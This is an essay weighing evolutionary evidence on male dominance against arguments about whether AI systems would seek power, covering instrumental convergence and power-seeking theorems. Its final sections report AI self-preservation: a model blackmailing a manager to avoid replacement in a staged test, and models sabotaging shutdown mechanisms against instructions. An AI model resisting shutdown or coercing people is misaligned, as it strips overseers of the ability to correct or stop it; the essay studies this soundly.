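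Males can outdo their rivals in many ways that involve no dominance:

- Searching: a male silk moth finds females by following their scent upwind, so a keener sense of smell can bring him more mates.
- Sperm competition: among the fruit flies whose females mated again quickly, a male's share of each female's offspring mattered far more than his number of mates.
- Courtship: male fruit flies with the *ebony* mutation, which court poorly, fall behind normal males when females are scarce.
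- Sneaking: in Alpine marmots, a dominant male can lose paternity when his family group contains many subordinate males, and Lardy, Cohas and colleagues (2012), in *Paternity and Dominance Loss in Male Breeders*, found that males who failed to monopolise reproduction in such groups were likely to lose their position the next year.
- Parental care: a male stickleback guards the eggs of several females in one nest, so a better guardian can raise more young.

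Male *Mercurialis* plants also varied more than females in reproductive success, and plants don't compete for rank. *Polygyny without wealth* found that among BaYaka foragers in Central Africa, popularity in gift games predicted which men had several wives. Men may be popular because they are generous, skilled or good company, none of which requires a wish to control other people.

High reproductive variance among males is not by itself evidence about dominance. Researchers have to measure whether higher-ranking males have more offspring.

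### Rank and offspring in male primates

Dominant male primates usually reproduce more than subordinate ones. *Fitness-Related Benefits of Dominance in Primates* (2012) pooled 94 studies of 25 species and found that dominant males had higher mating success and more offspring. At Amboseli in Kenya, male baboons that reach a high rank mate more and father more young, according to *Canine Length in Wild Male Baboons*.

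The mating advantage of high rank varies. In a collection of primate mating data published in 1991, the link between rank and mating was weaker in groups with more males, presumably because one male can't guard several females against many rivals. Berenstain and Wade's *Intrasexual Selection and Male Mating Strategies in Baboons and Macaques* also describes several circumstances in which subordinate males do better than their rank predicts.

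Huang, Arlet and colleagues, in *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates*, tested whether high rank brings greater benefits in steep hierarchies, where the higher-ranking animal wins nearly every encounter. They found no such effect on the benefits they measured, including mating and infant survival. They suspect that animals also get what they need in ways other than winning fights.

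### Status and children in 33 societies

The largest comparison for men is von Rueden and Jaeggi's *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (2016). They gathered 288 results from 46 studies and left out industrial societies to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. They measured status by physical formidability (such as height, strength or a record as a warrior), hunting ability, wealth or political influence.

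Their effect size is Fisher's Z, a rescaled correlation that is almost equal to the ordinary correlation when it is small. Across all the results it was 0.19, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Men of higher status therefore did better on average, but status accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation among men. For comparison, von Rueden and Jaeggi reanalysed the 1991 primate data and got 0.80 for male rank and mating success. That converts to a correlation of about 0.66, so rank accounted for about 44 per cent of the variation. (Their abstract gives 0.80 as the correlation itself, which overstates it.)

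The effect in men depended on the marriage system and on what the original researchers had counted:

| What status was compared with | Societies with polygyny | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success (wives, affairs, early marriage) | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Children's survival | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's youth, health or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

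Even in polygynous societies, the correlation between men's status and their mating success is a quarter of that for other male primates. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest the correlation is lower in humans because people depend on each other for food, weaker people can band together against a bully, and women may have more say in whom they mate with.

They also found that status did not matter less among foragers, who tend to be more egalitarian, than among people who farm or herd. The effect was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who grow crops in garden plots and 0.18 for those who use ploughs. It was 0.29 for herders, but that figure rests on only 15 results, and its interval overlaps the others.

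The link between status and reproduction can differ a great deal even between neighbouring or similar societies. Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, but warriors among the Waorani, who also live by gardening in the Amazon region, did not. Landowners in a nineteenth-century Swedish parish had more surviving children, but wealth poorly predicted selection in rural Finland at about the same time. Even among the Tsimane of Bolivia, the link between political influence and reproduction varied between villages with distance from the market town.

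This is good evidence that higher-status men tend to have more children, but weaker evidence about dominance. A good hunter or an admired elder has status without coercing anyone, which researchers call prestige. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found no detectable difference in this link between kinds of status, but they warn that their measures mix prestige with dominance. Height, for example, helps a man in a fight and also makes others prefer him as a leader.

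Studies of the Tsimane separate dominance from prestige better. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, a review of that research, men who could win physical confrontations had more children within marriage for their age, and so did men with prestige. Both groups also had more affairs. Only the prestigious men lost fewer children and tended to marry women who had started having children earlier. Marrying such women seemed to be the strongest link between status and reproduction. According to UC Santa Barbara's account of the same work, the main routes from status to reproduction were having a younger wife and being able to recruit allies. Dominance helped Tsimane men reproduce, but a man could do at least as well without it.

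Part of the link may also run from reproduction to status, since a man with many grown children and in-laws has more people to back him. Several of the original studies controlled for age, which only partly addresses this problem.

### How much change selection can produce

Whether any of this changes later generations depends on heredity. Breeders estimate the change with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

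R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, here averaged over fathers and mothers. Heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on to their children. R is the response, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

Suppose that researchers could score people's dominance drive, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the same genes affect the score in both sexes. Suppose also that men's opportunity for selection (I) is 1 and that the number of children a man has depends only on his drive. Fathers average 60, the highest average possible when I is 1. Mothers average 50 because the drive doesn't affect how many children women have. The parents together average 55, so the selection differential (S) is 5. If heritability (h²) is 0.05, the next generation averages 50.25.

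In a second population, I is only 0.16. Fathers average 54 and the parents together average 52, so S is 2. With h² at 0.5, the next generation averages 51. The drive grows four times as fast as in the first population because it is more heritable, even though men's reproduction is only about a sixth as unequal.

Among men in real populations, S is probably much smaller than in either example. The median I for men in the polygynous populations that Brown and colleagues compared was 0.29, so fathers could exceed other men by at most 0.54 standard deviations in any trait. If status correlates with surviving children at 0.3, fathers exceed other men in status by about 0.16 standard deviations. Selection on the drive to dominate must be weaker than selection on status, because the two are not perfectly correlated. If the drive correlates with status at 0.3, which is a guess, and raises reproduction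 only through status, fathers exceed other men in the drive by about 0.05 standard deviations. With an h² of 0.4, and with selection on fathers only, the drive would increase by about 0.01 standard deviations per generation.

That is too small to notice in a lifetime, but if it continued unchanged for a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years, it would add up to one standard deviation. Weak selection is therefore no objection to premise 3 as long as its direction stayed the same, which is much harder to establish.

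One reason to doubt that unequal reproduction selects for a drive to dominate is that many foragers punish men who try to dominate. *Whither dominance?* (Altschul, 2024) describes the standard theory, associated with the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, that groups shunned, exiled or even killed people who tried to take control. Altschul doubts that human societies were uniformly like this. Archaeologists have found lavish burials among the earliest remains of modern humans, and people seem to have become more hierarchical wherever a few could monopolise food. If he is right, selection may have favoured the drive in some places and periods and opposed it in others.

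### Whether dominance is inherited

Altschul defines dominance as a personality trait, a lasting tendency to strive for high position, rather than as rank. This is close to what premise 3 needs. He reports heritabilities of 0.22 to 0.63 from studies of human twins and of chimpanzee, bonobo and orangutan family trees, which would be enough for the calculation above. But he adds that relatives also share complicated social lives, so the figures are not conclusive. In the orangutan study, by Adams, King and Weiss, most of the genetic variation in personality was non-additive, meaning that it came from combinations of genes that are broken up when each parent passes on half of its genes. Such variation does not count towards h².

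Rank can run in families without any genetic cause. Shivani and colleagues explain in *Dominance rank and female reproductive success* that in many species where several breeding females live together, mothers help their daughters inherit their place in the hierarchy. A male bonobo's rank also depends heavily on his mother's. A researcher who saw only that relatives had similar ranks could mistake the mothers' help for genetic inheritance.

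Heritability measured today is also an uncertain guide to heritability in the past. If selection for a drive went on long enough, nearly everyone would carry the genes for it, and the remaining differences between people would owe little to heredity. This is why the number of fingers, an evolved trait, has almost no heritability. The breeder's equation requires heritable variation while selection was acting.

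### The wish and the muscle

Rank is a poor target for selection because it is relative. People breed for rank in cattle in the Aosta valley in the Italian Alps, where cows settle their order by pushing and posturing. Owners hold knockout tournaments and use the results in choosing which animals to breed from. Tuliozi, Mantovani and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic correlations of direct and indirect genetic components of social dominance*, analysed 37,996 of these duels between 8,789 cows over 20 years.

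A cow's own genes accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in who won, after allowing for differences in age and weight. Once the opponent's genes were included, the total heritability was close to zero. Every duel has one winner and one loser, so the average cow wins half the time however good at fighting the breed becomes. The genes that help a cow to win still spread among animals born from 2000 to 2015. The cows' genetic tendencies towards a deep chest, heavy front muscles and udder inflammation, which go with those genes, rose by more than chance would explain. Cows with genes for winning also took longer to conceive again after calving.

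Selection for winning thus changed the animals' bodies. The genetic correlations with muscle and chest depth were only about 0.25, so it may also have changed their temperament, but Tuliozi and colleagues did not measure how much a cow wanted to fight. Breeding for winners also had side effects that would leave a wild animal with fewer offspring. Similar effects in people would reduce S.

The swordtail fish *Xiphophorus birchmanni* is a clearer case in which dominance did not go with boldness. Male dominance was heritable and shared a genetic basis with size and growth, according to *Phenotypic and genetic integration of personality and growth under competition*. But bolder males tended to be less dominant, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Selection for dominance in these fish would favour large, fast-growing and possibly shy males.

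In other animals too, rank often depends on physical traits. *Social competition and selection in males and females* explains that male rank in deer, sheep and similar mammals tends to follow age, size and weight because these animals fight by pushing and ramming. Size matters less in horses, which fight by biting.

Chimpanzees provide better support for premise 3. In long-term data, males that scored high on trait dominance tended to hold high rank throughout life, and the association was strongest from early to middle adulthood. Altschul treats the trait as separate from rank, but human observers score it by rating animals on words such as "dominant" and "submissive", and their ratings may partly reflect which animals they have seen win.

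Von Rueden and Jaeggi analysed four kinds of male status, none of which measures how much a man wants status. They consider their result consistent with an evolved motive to seek status. They also suggest that evolution may have produced a flexible disposition, with each man adjusting his behaviour to inherited qualities such as strength or intelligence. In that case, all men could share the same drive, and strong men would pursue rank more eagerly because they were more likely to succeed.

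### Dominance without male competition for mates

If competition among males for mates were the main source of dominance, males should dominate females wherever a few males father most of the young. Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, tested this and other explanations using 253 studies of 121 primate species. They recorded who won contests between males and females, which made up 47 per cent of all contests on average.

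In the 151 populations with figures on winners, males won more than 90 per cent of contests between the sexes in 25, females did in 20, and the other 106 fell in between. Results can differ widely even within a species. Female patas monkeys won from none to 61 per cent of their contests with males, depending on the population.

Male reproductive skew, which measures how unequally males in a group share paternity, did not reliably predict male dominance. The direction of the link changed with the statistical model and the data included. This was the study's closest test of whether male reproductive variance leads to male dominance, and the result does not support that claim, although the researchers call skew an imperfect measure of males' ability to monopolise females.

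Other results fit the mating explanation better. Strict female dominance appeared in 53 per cent of the monogamous species and none of the polygynous ones. Males tended to win where they were more than 50 per cent heavier than females and where the animals lived on the ground, where females find it harder to escape. Huchard and colleagues propose that life on the ground let males defend more females. Males then fought each other more and evolved larger bodies and teeth, which they could also use against females. In this account, competition for mates leads to male dominance through weapons, even if males' drive to dominate doesn't change. But the researchers tested one factor at a time, and many of the factors occur together, so they can't say which ones are responsible.

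Lewis, Kirk and Gosselin-Ildari (2023), in *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power*, concluded that male-biased societies are the most common kind among primates. This is compatible with the 2025 finding, because a population where males win 80 per cent of contests counts as male-biased but falls short of strict male dominance. In the 2025 data, females in group-living species won only 18 per cent of contests on average. The newer study does contradict the older view that male rule is the default and everything else an exception.

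Females also dominate for reasons unrelated to mates. They won 92 per cent of contests against males in species that live in pairs and 82 per cent in solitary species, where females tend not to tolerate other breeding females nearby. Huchard and colleagues argue that competing with one another also makes females harder for males to beat.

Spotted hyenas are the best-known example outside the primates of females dominating males, which they do with the support of allies. *The Complementary Role of Gestures in Spotted Hyena (Crocuta crocuta) Communication* attributes their female-led hierarchy largely to scarce resources. High-ranking hyenas of both sexes feed for longer at carcasses, according to *By Reverence, Not Fear*. High-ranking females raise more young to maturity, while high-ranking males get more chances to mate.

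Dominance over the other sex can arise without selection for it. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* reports that females rank higher in groups with a larger share of males. One explanation is that losing a fight makes an animal more likely to lose the next one, so where males often fight each other, many keep losing and drop below the females in rank. Huchard and colleagues confirmed the link with the sex ratio. But this explanation also requires female dominance to rise with the proportion of fights that are between males, and they did not find this consistently.

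### Rank as a means to mates, or to food, safety and allies

There are two main explanations of why animals, including people, came to want rank. In the first, rank is a way for males to get mates. *Evolved but Not Fixed* applies it to humans, arguing that male-dominated hierarchies help men to monopolise several partners or younger ones, and that men's reproduction becomes more unequal as societies become more stratified. In the second, rank is a way to get food, safety and allies, which are useful to both sexes. Both are evolutionary explanations, but only the first relies on sexual selection, as premise 3 does. They lead to different expectations:

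| | If rank is a means to mates | If rank is a means to food, safety and allies |
|---|---|---|
| Who seeks it | Mainly the sex that competes for mates | Both sexes |
| What it brings | More mates and more births | Better survival for the animal and its young |
| When the drive is strongest | When there are mates to win | When food is short or danger is high, including late in life |

The evidence on who seeks rank supports both explanations. Females compete for it in many species, and the review of research on the Tsimane describes status competition among women as less overt than among men but equally important. A theory about male mating alone would not explain this. But men score higher than women on trait dominance, and male chimpanzees and orangutans score higher than females, which the second explanation does not predict. Among bonobos, by contrast, females are more assertive and hold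 the higher ranks. Smith (2016), commenting on the 33-society study in *Status effects on men's reproductive success*, describes status seeking as present in all human groups and most evident among men. This pattern fits a motive that both sexes share but that has been strengthened in men.

Men's status was more strongly associated with births and mating success than with children's survival. Von Rueden and Jaeggi conclude that status-seeking traits evolved more to win mates than to help men care for their young, but they are cautious because many children die of causes that a father's status could not prevent. Among primates, the 2012 synthesis found that dominant males mated more and that the infants of dominant females were more likely to survive their first year.

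The same synthesis found no significant effect of rank on how well females fed, which counts against food as the general reason for female hierarchies. There are clear exceptions, such as baboons, whose high-ranking females have been seen eating 30 per cent more than low-ranking ones. Huchard and colleagues also expected harsh or unpredictable climates to favour dominant females, but found no clear link. They caution that satellite data may miss local differences in food that matter to monkeys.

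Few researchers have tested when in life the drive is strongest, but some findings suggest that its purpose changes with age. Tsimane men had fewer affairs as they acquired more dependants. In many societies men's testosterone falls when they become fathers, and von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that fathers shift from pursuing mates to building a network of supporters. They add that status may insure older men against famine, illness and conflict. Among the Tsimane, high-status men had allies and suffered less respiratory illness, but they received no more food than other men did.

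The two explanations are hard to separate because one benefit can turn into the other. Allies and full stores make a man a more attractive husband, and having several wives gives him more in-laws to call on. The most direct test would measure the wish for rank separately from rank itself. Psychologists have questionnaires that distinguish a desire to control people from a desire for respect or for leadership. Researchers could give these to men and women in a society without contraception, then compare each person's answers with their number of mates and surviving children, and with their relatives' answers. This would show whether the wish to control others increases reproduction and by which route.

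## Whether the objection about AI power-seeking depends on Bateman's principle

Researchers have not settled whether people came to want rank mainly to win mates or mainly to secure food, safety and allies. The objection that machines would lack the human desire for power because they did not evolve may not depend on the answer. Bateman's principle matters to this objection only if the argument for it relies on competition among males.

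### What the holders of the objection claim

*Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) argued that "AI dystopias project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He blamed despots and serial killers on natural selection, which had shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in humans. He also found it telling that few forecasters imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. The science writer Michael Shermer (2017) repeated both points in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*.

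The argument in Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, excerpted in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, relies less on maleness. He writes that natural selection, an inherently competitive process, bundled human reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and accumulating resources. He argues that a designed system could just as easily think like the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip, which cheerfully cook themselves for people to eat.

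The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun made a similar case in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do", and argued that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports that LeCun still defended the conclusion at a conference in India in February 2026, saying "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them." This time, however, he traced the drive to humans being social animals who crave prestige.

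The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry gave the strongest recent version of the objection in March 2026, reprinted by Human Progress as *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*. Pinker and LeCun argue mainly that machines would have no lust for power. Boudry also denies that they would have reason to seek power as a means to other goals. He argues that evolved creatures have goals that persist across situations because survival and reproduction always matter. A chess program's goal of winning applies only within the game, and no chess engine has ever resisted a shutdown when it was about to deliver checkmate. If designers make every goal conditional, temporary and open to correction, he sees no reason for self-preservation to emerge.

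### Whether they rely on Bateman

None of these writers mentions Bateman in these texts or compares how much men and women vary in number of children. Zador and LeCun come closest. They write that male elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate, that male orangutans occasionally fight over females, and that females of both species show little interest in rank. They conclude that seeking dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence.

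Zador and LeCun's elephant example describes Darwin's competition among males, which implies that some males father many offspring and others few. But the example is only an illustration. Their argument depends on just two claims, that evolution produced the drive for dominance and that intelligence alone would not have. Either could be true even if male and female elephants had equal reproductive variance.

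Pinker's remark about "female lines" also depends on a sex difference. If women are as intelligent as men but less inclined to dominate, intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. Men do score higher on trait dominance, but the research on the Tsimane found that competition for status mattered as much to women as to men. Boudry quotes Pinker's point with approval but adds in a footnote that women too have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let others tamper with their life goals. An AI built "along female lines" might therefore resist being switched off even if it had no wish to rule anyone.

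Pinker, Zador, LeCun and Boudry therefore start at premise 4, the claim that the human desire for power comes from evolution and not from intelligence. They don't need premises 1 to 3, which offer one explanation of how evolution produced that desire.

### If Bateman's principle were false

Even if men and women varied equally in reproductive success everywhere, selection could still favour a wish for power, because it acts on differences among individuals.

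In the first imaginary village, everyone marries once and every woman has three children. Suppose that five of the ten couples push their way onto the best land and raise all three children, while each of the other couples loses one. Reproductive success varies equally in men and women, and I is only 0.04 for both. Yet the pushy couples, half the village, have raised 15 of the 25 surviving children. If pushiness is heritable, it will become more common in both sons and daughters.

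The same point holds in Tierra, a computer program with no sexes. Its short pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody chooses the winners. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, reports that they evolved into selfish replicators and parasites, and that deception and arms races also appeared. So the evolutionary half of premise 4 would survive if Bateman's principle failed, and the objection would lose little.

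### If Bateman's principle were true

Even if the first three premises were established, so that men want power because ambitious ancestors fathered more children, premise 5, that AI systems should not be expected to seek power by default, would not follow. AI systems lack that evolutionary history, but they could still seek power if something else can produce the desire. Offspring counts can't rule this out, because they don't test the second half of premise 4, that the desire does not come from intelligence.

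One of Pinker's own comparisons illustrates the gap. He says that fearing a takeover by clever machines makes about as much sense as fearing that jets, having outflown eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. Jets have no appetite for cattle because they have no meat-eating ancestors. But they do have wings, which they didn't inherit from birds, because wings are a good way to get lift. Premise 5 depends on whether seeking power is more like the appetite, which comes from ancestry, or more like the wings, which are there because they are useful.

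### Reasoning from human ambition

Some warnings about AI do assume that it would want power for its own sake. Boudry lists several comparisons that he thinks attribute human motives to AI without saying so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's future to the position of gorillas, which now depend on a more intelligent species. The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests that AI may become the "alpha predator". Other writers compare the arrival of advanced AI to that of Europeans in the Americas.

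The objection is strongest against anyone who infers from these cases that a machine would *want* to conquer, because a machine need not share the motives of human conquerors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Boudry criticises, made the same point before Pinker did. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) borrows the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazines that showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find them attractive. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like us than an alien, because the alien would at least have evolved.

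Bostrom then defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. This is close to Pinker's claim that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom and Pinker therefore agree on the point the objection is meant to establish but reach opposite conclusions about the danger.

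The objection also misses that the gorilla comparison can show how a more capable species does harm while pursuing ordinary goals. People have driven gorillas close to extinction by clearing forest and hunting, with no wish to rank above them.

### The instrumental argument

The more serious argument for expecting AI systems to seek power does not start from humans. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a critical post on a Utrecht University site, summarises his chess example, in which a system that aimed only to win at chess would gain by acquiring more computing power and removing anything in its way. The post treats this as a reason to doubt the theory, because the theory seems to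 make even simple chess programs frightening.

Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals, in such a wide range of situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For self-preservation, the reasoning has three steps:

1. An agent has a goal that extends into the future.
2. If it still exists then, it can do things that make success more likely.
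3. It therefore has a reason to keep existing, even if it places no value on its own survival.

An AI agent with a goal has a reason to avoid being shut down because, as Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." It also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because with different goals it would stop working towards its present ones. Resources and greater capabilities help with most goals too.

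Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for these tendencies. Most people in modern societies file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but nobody has a tax-return drive. Similarly, an AI could seek power without a dominance drive. An argument that machines lack such a drive therefore does not refute Bostrom's thesis, even if every premise about men is true.

The strength of the reason depends on how the goal treats an interruption. Suppose a robot sent for coffee succeeds 95 per cent of the time if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 10 per cent chance somebody will switch it off on the way. The robot can disable its off switch or leave it alone. The table gives the robot's expected score under three rules, where a success counts as 1.

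| How the goal scores a shutdown | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 0.855 | 0.95 |
| The same as an uninterrupted attempt | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| As a failure, but tampering with the switch scores zero | 0.855 | 0 |

Russell's remark applies to the top row, where disabling the switch raises the score. In the middle row, the robot has no reason to prefer either action. The bottom row resembles Boudry's proposal that designers add a clause setting the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown.

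Boudry is therefore right that the instrumental reason isn't inevitable and that it depends on the kind of goal an agent has. But his solution assumes that a trained system ends up with the goal its designers wrote down. Developers of large AI systems adjust a network until its behaviour scores well rather than setting its goals directly, and several different goals may produce the same scores in training. A reader who replied to Boudry on Human Progress made this objection, noting that much recent safety research concerns systems that learn something other than the specified objective.

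### Critics of the instrumental argument

Some philosophers accept the reasoning about means but dispute how much it proves. They ask how often a randomly chosen goal would favour power. Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on keeps ten others within reach. If a system's preferences among the eleven are random, the chance that its favourite outcome requires staying on is ten in eleven. If staying on kept only two others within reach, the chance would be two in three. Alex Turner and his colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

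The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the argument in a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?*. He grants that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires that are effectively drawn at random. In the published version, *Instrumental Divergence*, he finds that Sia would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and keep more options open. He finds no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that the argument gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

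Gallow calls another doubt fair but sets it aside. A system trained for a particular task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random. This weakens any argument based on how many possible goals would lead to power-seeking, because what matters is which goals training tends to produce. The system could still be unsafe, since the coffee robot wants exactly what its owner asked for and still gains by disabling its off switch.

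The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the mathematical results fall well short of the conclusion people draw from them, because a system that prefers to keep its own options open need not try to take away everyone else's. His criticism is strong against forecasts of human extinction but weaker against the modest prediction that capable systems will sometimes seek access, information or continued operation that nobody offered them. A critic of premise 5 needs only the modest prediction.

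An agent can also have a reason to do something without acting on it. Most people would find more money useful, but many never try hard to get it because they would have to give up other things they value. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to act on such reasons more often, since they will be better at recognising which means would work. But an intelligent agent will also recognise the drawbacks of seeking power, such as opposition from the people it alarms.

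Boudry's chess engine is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it can choose only among legal moves, and none of those moves can prevent someone from shutting it down. Its passivity is therefore not evidence of how a system would behave if it could run commands on a computer, send messages and obtain passwords. Omohundro's example errs in the other direction, because an ordinary chess program can't acquire more hardware even when that would help it.

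Pinker responds to the argument by criticizing its best-known example, an AI that turns everything into paper clips. He calls the scenario self-refuting because it requires a system clever enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. He argues that intelligence includes choosing actions that balance conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends.

This reply conflicts with Pinker's other argument, that goals are separate from intelligence. If they are, a system can understand perfectly what people want without being motivated by it, just as a fraudster understands his victims' wishes. One commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker had spent years in the debate without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. That is a little harsh, since he does discuss systems that pursue a goal regardless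 of its side effects. But he treats the danger as a misunderstanding, and the coffee robot is dangerous without misunderstanding anything.

### What human dominance suggests about machines

The two explanations of dominance have different implications for machines. If men evolved to want rank because it brought them mates, the desire served a purpose that no AI system has. The human case would then be weak evidence about machines, and inferring AI ambition from human ambition would be the mistake that Pinker describes. This is the only point at which a Bateman-style account of men supports the objection.

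If both sexes evolved to want rank because control of food, territory and allies helped with almost everything, then natural selection, which can't plan, favored a general-purpose means. That would be some evidence for instrumental convergence. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that even among animals, dominance is often a way to get the best mates or the most food.

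The evidence would be weak, however, because many species could arrive at the same means simply because all animals need food and safety. An AI system shares fewer needs with them, although it depends on computing power and on continued access to whatever it works with. Natural selection also favors only one result, the number of descendants, whereas Bostrom's thesis covers agents with very different final goals.

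If Bateman's principle turned out to be false, that would not be a reason to worry less about AI seeking power. It would undermine the idea that humans seek power because it helped male ancestors win mates, an explanation that makes human ambition look peculiar to our species. The other explanation, that power seems useful to almost any agent, would remain.

### Training as a substitute for evolution

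Even if evolution is the only source of the human wish for power, AI systems might acquire something similar by other means.

Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of people scheming, bargaining for their lives and holding on to office. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that one could predict the motives of a mind copied from a human brain, because it might inherit them. A language model copies human text rather than a brain, so the inheritance is much less direct. But the objection's premise that AI has no evolutionary history is only half true of a system that learned from the records of an evolved species. Boudry accepts that models can imitate lying and manipulation, and he considers that reason enough not to give today's AI agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. He denies that the imitation amounts to a lasting motive.

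Rewarding success is another possible source of power-seeking. Developers give a model tasks, score the results and adjust the model so that whatever it did in successful attempts becomes more likely. If attempts that obtained extra permissions succeeded more often, training could strengthen the tendency to obtain them without anyone intending it. The author interviewed in Executive Functions' *The God Test* compares the training of a language model to natural selection. The comparison is only partly right, because both processes keep what works regardless of why it works, but training adjusts a single system and doesn't require it to survive or reproduce.

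Boudry answers that companies also train against bad behaviour. They retrain a model that deceives people, so deception is a disadvantage. That is true of deception they detect, but retraining can't directly penalise what the graders miss, and it might teach a system to avoid only the kinds of misconduct that graders recognise.

### Selection among AI systems

AI systems may also develop an evolutionary history of their own. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition among companies already subjects AI to natural selection, which will favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that the process looks more like the domestication of animals, because people decide which systems get copied and choose obedient and helpful ones. According to the abstract reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they hold that evolution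 becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They worry that current methods are moving towards ecosystem scenarios. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that uses a language model to rewrite coding agents and keeps the promising versions. Boudry objects that this is still a breeder scenario, because humans chose the coding tests that decide which versions count as promising.

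Müller and his colleagues also argue that domestication is a misleading comparison. Farmers chose animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which had no effect on who was in control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which narrows the lead that lets humans stay in control. Boudry replies that chess computers became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. As before, this reply fails because a chess computer cannot act outside the game, however strong it gets.

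Boudry is more convincing on decentralised copying. Many people can now copy and modify openly published AI systems, and Müller and his colleagues see this as closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry points out that countless farmers bred crops and dogs with no central plan, and that their varied preferences produced varied breeds. A criminal might still breed an AI for attacks, but the harm would come from the criminal's purpose.

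The two sides agree on what would happen if AI systems reproduced without supervision. Boudry thinks the release of "feral" systems is plausible at some point, and he expects them to resist eradication because every failed attempt would favour the ones that are hardest to remove. He compares the likely result to the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software. So even Boudry, the objection's most careful defender, treats the absence of natural selection as a condition that people must maintain. In a statement from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI might replace or at least dominate humans. None of these scenarios involves competition for mates, because software has no sexes and reproduces by copying itself.

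### What AI systems have done so far

Pinker repeated his argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for a 2019 collection on AI, where he could add that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. The evidence since then is harder to summarise.

In one simulation that Boudry discusses, Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, played an email agent at a fictional firm. It learned that a manager planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement. Boudry interprets this as storytelling. He argues that the scenario contained so many hints that blackmail was the obvious next event, and that a model given the setup of a thriller will continue the story as one. This is a reasonable reading of that case because the scenario was so heavily staged.

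In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risky AI behaviour, gave 13 language models simple tasks in an environment with a mechanism that would shut the model down. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes interfered with the mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to. The results changed a good deal with the wording and placement of the instructions.

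Boudry and a reader argued about this experiment beneath his essay on Human Progress. Boudry said that behaviour so sensitive to wording is a sign of role-play rather than a stable goal of staying alive. The reader agreed that the models had no stable drive for self-preservation, but said their behaviour still contradicted Boudry's claim that today's models are "completely indifferent" to shutdown. The reader added that if a model can be said to care about finishing a task, it is natural to say that it also cares about not being stopped halfway.

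The reader's argument is stronger. The experiment supplied the two things Bostrom's argument requires, an unfinished task and a way to avoid interruption, and the argument doesn't depend on a love of life. But Boudry is right that a tendency that rewording can remove is far from a plan to take over the world. He accepts that a system capable of that would have genuine goals, and denies only that intelligence alone would produce them.

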